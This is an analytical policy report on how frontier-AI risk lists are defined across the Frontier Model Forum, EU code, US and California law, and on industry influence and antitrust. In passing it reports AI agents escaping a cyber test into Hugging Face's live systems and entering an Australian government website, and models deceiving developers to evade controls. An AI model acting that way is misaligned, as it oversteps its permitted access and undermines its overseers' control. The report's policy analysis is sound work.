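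California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, according to the State Assembly's analysis. But developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

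The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Act, points out that three of the Act's four kinds of critical incident require no harm. The commentary, written by a non-lawyer, interprets the clause on loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's live systems during an internal cyber test. On the commentator's reading, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the escape. The EU code would probably have required a report within five days, since it treats a serious cyberattack as an incident in its own right. California's law wouldn't have required a report for the escape alone, because nobody was injured. The attack also fit the conduct described in California's definition of catastrophic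 risk, which includes cyberattacks by AI systems with little human supervision, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion.

The Forum's list doesn't help much when a model escapes without doing damage, because it was meant for frameworks, which deal with what a model might do, not for incident rules. But such an escape is good evidence that a worse one is possible. By waiting for an injury, California may miss the warnings that would be most useful for preventing a catastrophe.

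### Where the EU goes further

Harmful manipulation is the clearest addition to the Forum's list. The EU code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Examples would include a model that held millions of tailored conversations to put people off voting, or one that spent weeks persuading a single finance minister. The Forum's severity test would exclude both unless they led to deaths or very large losses.

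The four specified risks are also a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the chapter as requiring companies to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's examples include risks to mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security and the concentration of power. A market crash caused by AI trading agents that obeyed every instruction falls outside the Forum's three domains, but a signatory of the code would have to consider it as a risk to economic security.

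The code's method of identifying risks differs as well. Like the Forum, it gives weight to harms that happen fast or are hard to reverse, but these are only "contributing" characteristics, so a slow harm can still be systemic. It also considers whether a risk grows with the number of people who use a model, which isn't among the Forum's four features. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 dangerously dependent on it, that would be 100 people for a product with 1 million users and 30,000 for one with 300 million. The developer of the larger product would have more reason to treat the flaw as a systemic risk.

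The range of risks is still limited, because each must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Employers were using biased hiring software long before those models existed, so a company could argue that hiring discrimination is a general problem with AI that the chapter doesn't cover. In the statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models. They also said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

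The Forum and the American drafters also differ on how safe a model must be. The Forum left the question to public debate, while the FRONTIER Act would accept safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge this, so the decision would not rest only on the company's own opinion. But it is hard to see how anyone would compare the benefits of a cancer drug with a small chance of a pandemic.

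### Matching lists without matching tests

The testing institutes match the Forum most closely on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The UK and US governments differ on autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute has researchers working on autonomous systems, while the US Commerce Department didn't name loss of control when it gave CAISI its new remit. The remit introduces its list of risks with "such as", so CAISI could add loss of control. But the department also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which is a reason to leave it out, since the Forum itself calls autonomy entirely novel.

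NIST's draft, AI 800-1, excludes most of the subject of loss of control because its guidance concerns misuse, which requires a person who wants to do harm. A model that pursues its own goal involves no such person. The omission therefore doesn't show that NIST's staff considered the risk and dismissed it.

People who use the same terms for these risks may still measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of a governance proposal, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control, or even cyber and CBRN abilities. The proposal would leave CAISI to develop them later with the companies it measures. The proposal also attached duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. The reviewers compare this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents.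 Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to "identify and manage serious risks", allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said what counts as a serious risk, which companies the rules will cover or how large the penalties will be.

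The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into OpenAI agents that had got into an Australian government health website. The reviewers recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents, and the government has accepted their recommendations. If Australian legislators start from that case, their first definition may well be about AI systems that exceed their instructions, the domain the Forum has published least about.

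## Did the Forum's wording reach officials?

Some of the Forum's wording probably reached officials, but in guidance on how to test models, not in the lists of risks. The Forum has answered five US government requests for comment. In one case, the official text is available from both before and after the Forum's letter, and the later version includes much of what the Forum asked for. But other groups had also asked for changes, and the Forum hadn't asked the government to change which risks it covered.

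### A guideline before and after the Forum's letter

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of its AI 800-1 guidance. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) replied on 9 September with four requests. The institute published a second draft under the same title (2025) the following January.

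| The Forum's request | First draft | Second draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify whether the guidance uses a marginal risk approach | Compares a model with other tools, without using the term | Uses the term and applies it to the whole document | Met |
| Explain which outside experts count, and whether they must be scientists | Experts with "relevant expertise and responsibilities" | A note lists scientists, biosecurity specialists, police and others | Partly met |
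| Stress that publishing details of tests can be dangerous | Already leaves out details that would endanger the public | Adds warnings about sensitive details | Mostly met |
| Distinguish a model from the system built around it | Mostly about models | Suggests testing both, but the glossary doesn't explain the difference | Mostly met |

The request about marginal risk is the most likely case of influence. In the first draft, the institute told developers to compare a model's help with the other resources an attacker has. The Forum asked whether the institute meant this "explicitly" as a marginal risk approach, and four months later the institute used the term. It cited a report by the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, and a paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues, which it had already cited in the first draft for the same comparison. It didn't cite the Forum, which had quoted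 the NTIA's definition in its letter. So the Forum may have prompted the institute to use the term, but it didn't supply the idea or the definition.

The institute also applied marginal risk more widely than the Forum had suggested. The Forum recommended it for major dangers to public safety, such as CBRN weapons, but thought absolute risk might be better for some harms to society, such as bias. The institute applied marginal risk to every misuse in its guidance, including sexual images of real people made without their consent.

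Both drafts of AI 800-1 count existing AI models among an attacker's alternatives, whoever persuaded the institute to do so. California's legislators came to a different view and excluded other foundation models in SB 53.

The Forum seems to have wanted a narrower description of experts than it got. It gave microbiologists, virologists and other PhDs with laboratory experience as examples of the people developers should consult about biology. The institute's note on chemical and biological risks mentions scientific research, but alongside law enforcement, national security and biodefence, and it refers to a US government policy on dangerous research. The institute also made the main text vaguer by replacing a sentence the Forum had praised, about consulting outside experts to find gaps in a developer's list of threats, with a short reference to "expert opinions".

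The first draft already met part of the Forum's third request. The Forum suggested that developers could publish some of their test prompts and hide the rest, and the institute had asked for only "a representative subset" of the test data. The second draft adds a warning that a company may need to limit what it shares, perhaps sharing only with national security authorities, and a footnote about weighing the benefits of transparency against the danger of exposing sensitive threat details. Both additions are close to what the Forum wanted.

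### Changes that the Forum didn't ask for

The institute made several other changes that developers would probably welcome. In the first draft, companies were supposed to share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could publicise any failings. The second draft leaves this out and suggests sharing the information with other developers and companies "to advance the science of AI safety". The first draft also said that a company might need to modify, delay or cancel a release if it couldn't manage the risk. The second mentions only modifying or delaying it.

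The Forum requested neither change in its letter. Someone else may have requested them, or the institute's staff may have decided on them independently. A reader who knew only that the Forum had commented and that the guidance had become gentler might wrongly attribute the changes to the Forum.

Thresholds are a good example. In the first draft, the institute told developers to set a risk threshold for each threat, meaning a level of risk they considered unacceptable. In the second, it told them to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards. This is closer to the capability thresholds the Forum discussed in a brief a month later, but it was GovAI that had asked the institute not to base release decisions on risk thresholds and to consider capability thresholds too.

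Several groups could claim some credit. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and the Forum member Meta, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback. NIST (2025) thanked "a variety of stakeholders", and a later update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) reports that more than 70 experts contributed feedback. The official notice of the second draft, which FR Tracker reproduces, attributes changes to public comments without naming any commenter.

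The list of risks hardly changed. Both drafts open with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of adults who didn't consent. The institute removed only one item from its opening list, that models might "aid deception and obfuscation", which the Forum hadn't mentioned. The item seems to have come from Biden's executive order, whose drafters were worried about models deceiving people to escape their control. That isn't a kind of misuse, so the institute may have been correcting a mistake.

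The institute also kept the guidance limited to misuse. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had pointed out that developers would need separate guidance on accidents and on misaligned AI. MIRI has worried about uncontrollable AI since long before the Forum existed. The Forum didn't raise the subject, though nine months later it named autonomous behaviour as a consensus risk.

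This comparison can't show whether the Forum influenced the first draft. The Forum joined the institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, five months before that draft. But the consortium had more than 200 members, so membership gave the Forum no special access.

### Biology, the AI Action Plan and testing standards

The Forum's other letters are harder to connect to particular results. In October 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) asked for ideas about specialised scientific models, such as those that design proteins. It said only that the answers "may inform" the institute's approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), sent on 3 December, recommended research on several questions:

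- whether a general-purpose model could operate a specialised biological model for somebody who lacks the training
- how much it could help at each stage of making a threat, which the Forum divided into design, build, test and release
- whether it could help people hide what they were making
- what it knows about where laboratories store pathogens and how they protect them

Six weeks later, the second draft of AI 800-1 included a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The letter could have influenced the appendix, but officials had very little time to use it. The appendix's notes cite the institute's request for ideas but not the Forum's answer. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and RAND, and the institute's own tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

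The Frontier Model Forum also listed in its letter the three testing methods that appeared in its biology taxonomy 17 days later. Officials therefore saw the list before the public did, but its terms were already common, so finding them in later government documents would be weak evidence that officials took them from the Forum.

In the letter, the Forum told the institute that government safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for what to publish about dangerous biological tests. This part of the letter suggests that the Forum wanted officials to lead. The following March, however, the Forum published its own three-tier system for that purpose. It may have been unwilling to wait, or it may have meant the system as a starting point for officials.

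That same month, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It described its work as focusing "primarily" on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, and didn't mention loss of control. Three months later, it reported that its members agreed on three risk domains, only two of which had appeared in its letter to the White House.

US policy later that year was much closer to the letter than to the report. In June, the Commerce Department didn't name loss of control in CAISI's new remit. The White House's July AI Action Plan named cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons as possible national security risks from the most powerful models. It also called for the government to work with developers to evaluate these models.

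This is consistent with the Forum having influenced the administration, but it probably would have happened anyway. American officials had been listing biological, chemical and cyber risks since 2023. The Forum also mostly asked the government to continue work it was already doing, such as supporting research on measuring AI and cooperating with Britain's institute, so a government that ignored the letter could still have met most of its requests. The Forum's suggestion of facilities for testing models at places such as Sandia National Laboratories was more distinctive, so a new facility there would be better evidence of its influence than another official mention of biological weapons.

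The lack of a citation is weak evidence that officials didn't use the Forum's wording. The White House had asked respondents to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse their responses "without attribution", and the Forum's letter ends with that sentence. Officials could therefore have copied whole paragraphs without naming the Forum.

In September 2025 the Forum commented on NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered NIST the expertise and consensus of the Forum's members. NIST promised no more than to consider comments that arrived by 12 September, the date of the Forum's letter. This route could matter more than the others because NIST wants the document to fit with international standards on AI testing, so any wording it adopted could spread well beyond one American agency.

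The newest comment the Frontier Model Forum lists is dated 9 March 2026 and concerns the security of AI agents. Officials chose the subject, since CAISI had asked for information and NIST had announced an initiative on standards for agents three weeks before the Forum replied. Three months later, NIST was still working on some of its guidance for agents, so there was little to check for the Forum's wording.

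### Whom do officials cite?

A citation shows that officials knew about a document and thought it worth mentioning, but not that they changed anything because of it. Even so, if the Forum were an important source of official thinking, some of its briefs should appear in the notes of AI 800-1, which covers many of the same subjects.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft doesn't mention the Forum in its main text or its 111 endnotes. By then the Forum had published eight issue briefs, including ones on evaluations, biological tests and cyber defence. The AI Alliance had urged the institute to integrate and build on the Forum's best practices for evaluations. The institute may have done so without citing them.

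The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft cited all six of the Forum's current members, but not the Forum itself. One note supports the 
institute's advice on listing threats with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up called Magic. Another refers to safety policies that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others had prepared for the British summit of 2023.

This is easy to explain in the first draft, because the Forum had published only two briefs before the month the draft appeared, one about red-teaming and the other about measuring computing power. That explanation was much weaker by January 2025, but the institute still cited primary sources, such as OpenAI's report on o1 and Anthropic's updated policy, instead of the Forum's summaries. That is good research practice, but it also suggests that officials didn't need the Forum to find out what its members were doing.

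NIST's notes can't show whether the EU code's drafters, British testers or the International AI Safety Report used the Forum's work. They also had more of it to cite, because the Forum published all its technical reports after the second draft of AI 800-1. The most useful citation would be one that used the June 2025 report on risk domains to justify an official text's choice of risks. Citing the report only as an example of company practice would show that officials were observing the industry, but not necessarily following it.

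### How a voluntary brief could gain legal weight

Legislators can give the Forum's work legal weight without naming it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but doesn't define the last term. The Forum has repeatedly reported an "emerging consensus" among developers, so a company or a court looking for such practices would probably find its briefs quickly.

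Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to following the Forum's advice to layer several safeguards against biological misuse, by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring how people use it. Six months later, the developer turns off the monitoring to save money. The Forum can't punish it, but putting the voluntary advice in its framework made that advice a legal duty under California's SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million each time a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

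A developer could also do much less. The law requires it to describe its approach to such practices, and it might write that it considered the Forum's advice and chose a different method. The clause doesn't clearly forbid that. A regulator who wanted to object would first have to show that a consensus existed, and companies outside the Forum could reasonably reply that nobody had consulted them.

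The Forum's documents might even help a company defend a weak policy. A developer with an unusually high threshold for biological risk could point out that the Forum had called its members' six versions "slight variations", and that its own fell within the same range. Without a written rule, it would be difficult to show that the developer had broken one.

The Forum's technical reports could also influence how officials apply the EU code. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and officials judging one will need evidence of what leading companies do, for which the reports are an obvious source. But the state of the art normally means the best available practice, which can be much better than what most companies do. Meta has published numerical cut-offs for its cyber tests, while the Forum reports that developers mostly have to use their own judgement. An EU official could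 conclude that Meta had set the standard and that the practice the Forum describes falls short of it.

The summaries also go out of date whenever members rewrite their frameworks. The Forum isn't the only possible authority, either. In April 2026, Oxford researchers published the study *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*.

A formal standard would carry more weight than any of this. In his testimony to Congress, Meserole mentioned a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" at INCITS, an American body that writes information technology standards. He said that the Forum contributes to standards efforts but did not specify its role in this one. If INCITS completes the standard and it becomes a national one, California's clause would cover it directly, whether or not six companies amount to an industry consensus. Its list of risks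 would then be well worth comparing with the Forum's.

### What the Forum told Congress

Meserole testified to a House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure on 4 June 2026. His written statement is mostly about cyberattacks. He mentions CBRN threats in a footnote about information sharing. He doesn't present loss of control as a separate risk, although the Forum had done so a year earlier. He does discuss autonomous agents, but as tools for attackers and defenders and as software companies have to secure.

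Meserole mainly argued that recent models' hacking skills shouldn't have surprised anyone. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 87% a year later. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. He concluded that policymakers had been poorly informed.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would close the gap in California's definition on help with cyberattacks, came about seven weeks later. The timing is consistent with the Forum having influenced the bill, but little else supports that. Meserole didn't propose a definition or mention California's. Mythos had also made AI hacking a major subject in Washington by then, so a legislator could have noticed the gap without the Forum's help.

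Meserole's warning about adversarial distillation would be easier to trace. Adversarial distillation is training a model on a stronger model's answers without the owner's permission, which can copy the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole told the subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the government also dealt with distillation, and he asked for clearer guidance on it. Distillation is a security risk, and it also lets foreign competitors cheaply copy the products of the Forum's members.

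If Congress acts on distillation, however, the Forum will have been only one of several organizations that raised the issue. Three of its members had taken it to the public or to Congress by the time the Forum first published anything about it. Google published a report on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI wrote to another House committee the same day. Anthropic followed on 23 February, the same day as the Forum's brief.

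The companies also deal with the executive branch directly. According to Meserole, many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with CAISI. The US institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, then used what it had learned in its guidance. Officials who test a company's model can ask its engineers how they define a dangerous cyber ability, and may well adopt the answer. That influence would come from a member rather than the Forum, and it would not appear in the Forum's public comments.

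### Manipulation as a test case

Manipulation is a better test of who influenced whom than biological or cyber risks, because the EU included it in its list of risks and the Forum did not.

The experts drafting the EU code published their first version in November 2024. It listed six main systemic risks: cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had cut the compulsory list to the four risks in the final code, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

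| Date | Text | Manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| May and July 2023 | Two research papers, partly by company staff | Included |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Left out |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Included, as persuasion |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Disinformation, in Recital 110 |
| November 2024 | First draft of the EU code | Included |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU code | Included |
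| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Removed |
| June 2025 | The Forum's list of domains | Left out |
| July 2025 | Final EU code | Included |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's revised framework | Added |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Included, as harmful manipulation |

The EU's drafters kept manipulation in the final code, although they had a good opportunity to drop it in the spring of 2025 if they were following the Forum or its members. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from its main framework, and the Forum published a list without it three weeks before the final code. The drafters had a reason to keep manipulation because Recital 110 of the AI Act already mentioned disinformation and threats to democratic values.

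The EU's drafters cut their list from six risks to four, which brought it closer to the Forum's. They reclassified automated AI research as a possible source of other risks and moved discrimination to the list of further risks that companies should consider. Companies may have argued for these changes, and they could comment on the drafts directly. But the drafters had settled on their four categories three months before the Forum published its three. All five of the Forum's listed comments went to American agencies, so there is no public record linking the Forum to the EU's list.

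After July 2025, the changes went in the other direction, from officials to companies. Google had signed the code, and within about two months it had a threshold for manipulation. Google appears to have been following a government, but it may also have been returning to an old concern, since Google DeepMind researchers had helped write the May 2023 paper that included persuasion.

The evidence is better for OpenAI, which wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with Californian and EU law in mind. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so the EU rules are the likely reason the framework covers it. But OpenAI didn't put persuasion back into its Preparedness Framework. The EU may have changed what OpenAI has to assess and report without changing what would make it withhold a model.

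Anthropic signed the code too, but its July 2026 policy still has no threshold for manipulation, and neither do the American laws. Developers might have influenced the drafters of those laws, but the drafters could equally have been worried about free speech, or have preferred harms that a court can measure in deaths and dollars. On manipulation, the order of events is consistent with European officials leading and two of the Forum's members partly following. Researchers at those two companies had helped write down the idea in 2023.

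## Should AI developers define the list?

Companies that sign the EU code must assess large-scale manipulation, a risk that the Forum left off its list. If the drafters had adopted the industry's three domains, five of the Forum's six members would not have had this duty. Critics of industry-written lists worry about such omissions, while defenders reply that developers know the models best.

### What developers bring

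Unlike most outsiders, a developer can study a model months before release, with its safeguards switched off, and compare it with every earlier version. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an American body should test the most powerful models before the public gets them. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire world-class specialists and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

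Another argument for letting developers define the list is that they can act faster than government. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. The Forum's record gives this some support. Officials and companies argued over a possible jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, and by that autumn the Forum had published a scale for rating jailbreaks. By contrast, after four years, US officials had still not settled which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law.

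Companies can also privately share information that would be dangerous to publish, such as how to get past a rival's safeguards against biological misuse. An agency that wants to justify a rule in public can less easily use such evidence.

OpenAI also argues that requiring all developers to meet the same standard would keep careful ones from losing business to careless ones. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

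These are good reasons to consult developers, but weaker reasons to let them define the list. Developers can give test results to officials, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when the US institute tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Governments hold the secret information about nuclear weapons. Companies can also delete a definition as quickly as they can revise it, within months. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the Forum had published one from the version of Anthropic's rules in force that January.

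OpenAI's latest proposal for a common measure shows why inside knowledge is useful but not enough. The company wants to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its own progress even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

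Few outsiders could have offered that. But a perplexity score doesn't measure whether a model can help someone grow a virus, and two companies' scores are comparable only if they test on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and it would have to rely mostly on those to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely clever.

### Whose interests does the list serve?

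Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider, as a way for the industry to gain influence, and thirteen mentioned advocacy. These are expert opinions, so they can't show how often capture happens. Still, they suggest that the Forum's policy against lobbying misses the main concern, because the Forum can set an agenda through a shared list of catastrophic risks without lobbying legislators.

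The Forum's list includes systems that take over AI research, which several of its members are trying to build. Companies looking for an easy list would have left these out, which is a fair defence of the list. The defence is weaker for the Forum's later work, which has compared members' thresholds for biology and cyberattacks but not for automated research.

Other critics think the companies want heavy rules because such rules would hurt smaller competitors more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for compulsory risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture" and argued that big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs.

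Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. A $10 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year, and 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and the EU's drafters aimed their safety chapter at only a few companies. Safety advocates also argue that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that people can download and modify. A model that could coach someone through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if its developer had only 30 employees.

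A safeguard can favour one kind of company without anyone intending it. Suppose a standard requires developers of models with dangerous biological abilities to monitor how people use them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that, and by July 2025 every Forum member's framework already included automatic monitoring. But a company that publishes its model's weights can't monitor use, because the model runs on other people's computers. The standard might be justified, since nobody can withdraw published weights, but it would also remove a cheaper competitor from the market.

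The timing makes people suspicious. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against corporate concentration, accepts that many in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety. He adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper rivals. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models had come within just over four months of the leading closed American ones. People can sincerely believe in a rule and still be slower to notice its flaws because they profit from it.

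The same list could justify both the fear that the rules will be too weak and the fear that they will be too heavy. It might barely cover automated research or manipulation, where strict rules would slow the largest companies down, but cover published weights at length, where strict rules would mostly slow down others. Asking who would lose money because of each item is therefore more useful than asking whether the list as a whole is strict.

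The Forum has no power to punish a member, and the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026 isn't binding. The Common Dreams article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concluded that self-regulation is "tantamount today to no regulation". That slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI did pause its training and California can fine a large developer for breaking promises in its own framework. But the companies don't claim that voluntary rules are enough. Amodei wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and suggested letting the government block training or releases.

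### Would a government list look different?

Eighty per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, according to an April 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for doing so, and criticises the current system, in which companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. Under the plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. This scheme is based on the official categories for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would then check the companies from inside.

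The hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These are very nearly the Forum's three domains, even though the document was written by people who don't want companies in charge. If their proposal had been adopted in 2025, the headings might well have been the same. The proposal would have changed who decides how much help with a weapon is too much, who checks that decision, and what happens to a company that ignores it. The Forum has mostly left these matters to its members, and the case for taking them away from developers is much stronger than the case for rewriting the headings.

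A list defined by the government also has weaknesses, because a new administration can change it, while an industry list can stay in place. President Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The next administration left loss of control out of CAISI's remit, while the Forum included it on its list.

On 4 December 2026, Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, attended the Buckingham Palace launch of a set of voluntary principles for AI. He said such principles begin to address questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone", The National reported in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

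### What competition law allows

Antitrust law limits how far developers could write the rules, even if everyone wanted them to, because it is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

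Suppose six developers agree on a test for whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, publish it, and each decide separately what to do with the results. That resembles ordinary standard-setting. Now suppose they also agree not to sell any model that scores above 70% until the following January. Customers can't buy a better model from any of them for the rest of the year, so the companies have restricted supply together and may be liable under antitrust law even if their motive was safety.

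In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price on the theory that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. To defend a joint slowdown, a developer would have to make an argument close to the one the Court rejected.

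Amodei ran into this problem in September 2026, when he proposed that developers coordinate a slower pace. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September at Georgetown University (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson didn't name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

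Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers, while the exemption would let those same companies cooperate with each other.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote more sharply that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. But he wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, and that the disagreement is over who writes them and who gets to take part.

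Developers may not need an antitrust waiver for the work they do now. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't think his company needed one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities have already said companies may share cybersecurity information. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025 without an exemption, though only after about a year of legal work.

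In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers without names. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress. One recalled "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might even stop agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

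Many of them would welcome official guidance, however. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, which is much closer to what these experts support than to what Amodei wanted. The Forum could use a letter to learn how far its members may go in agreeing on thresholds, without harming competitors.

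### A self-regulator for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all Forum members, want a stronger body than the Forum. On 24 September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to set one up without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body.

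Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and gets its funding from them. FINRA writes rules, inspects and investigates firms, and can discipline or expel them. The Cato Institute (2026) describes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, as a public backstop. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

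The Chinese financial journalist 李 gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned tasks in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have made. The table compares these plans with the two existing bodies.

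| | The Forum | SAFA, as planned | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Definitions, advice and research | Standards for testing, incident reports and audits | Binding rules |
| Checks on companies | None | Accredited auditors; perhaps its own tests | Inspections and investigations |
| Penalties | None | Not announced | Discipline and expulsion |
| Public supervisor | None | None | The SEC |
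| Companies | Six members | Three founders; membership rules undecided | US brokerage firms |

SAFA would be a clear improvement on the Forum because a company that says it has tested for biological risks would have to satisfy an auditor with recognised qualifications. SAFA would still be much weaker than FINRA. Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because US law generally requires those that deal with the public to be members, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its model.

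The lack of a supervising agency also matters for competition law. Courts have sometimes shielded conduct from antitrust claims when the SEC closely supervises it. No such agency would supervise SAFA, yet SAFA would probably have more influence than the Forum over which products reach the market. Ferguson's suspicion would apply more strongly to a body that competitors run and that can decide whether to certify a rival's auditor.

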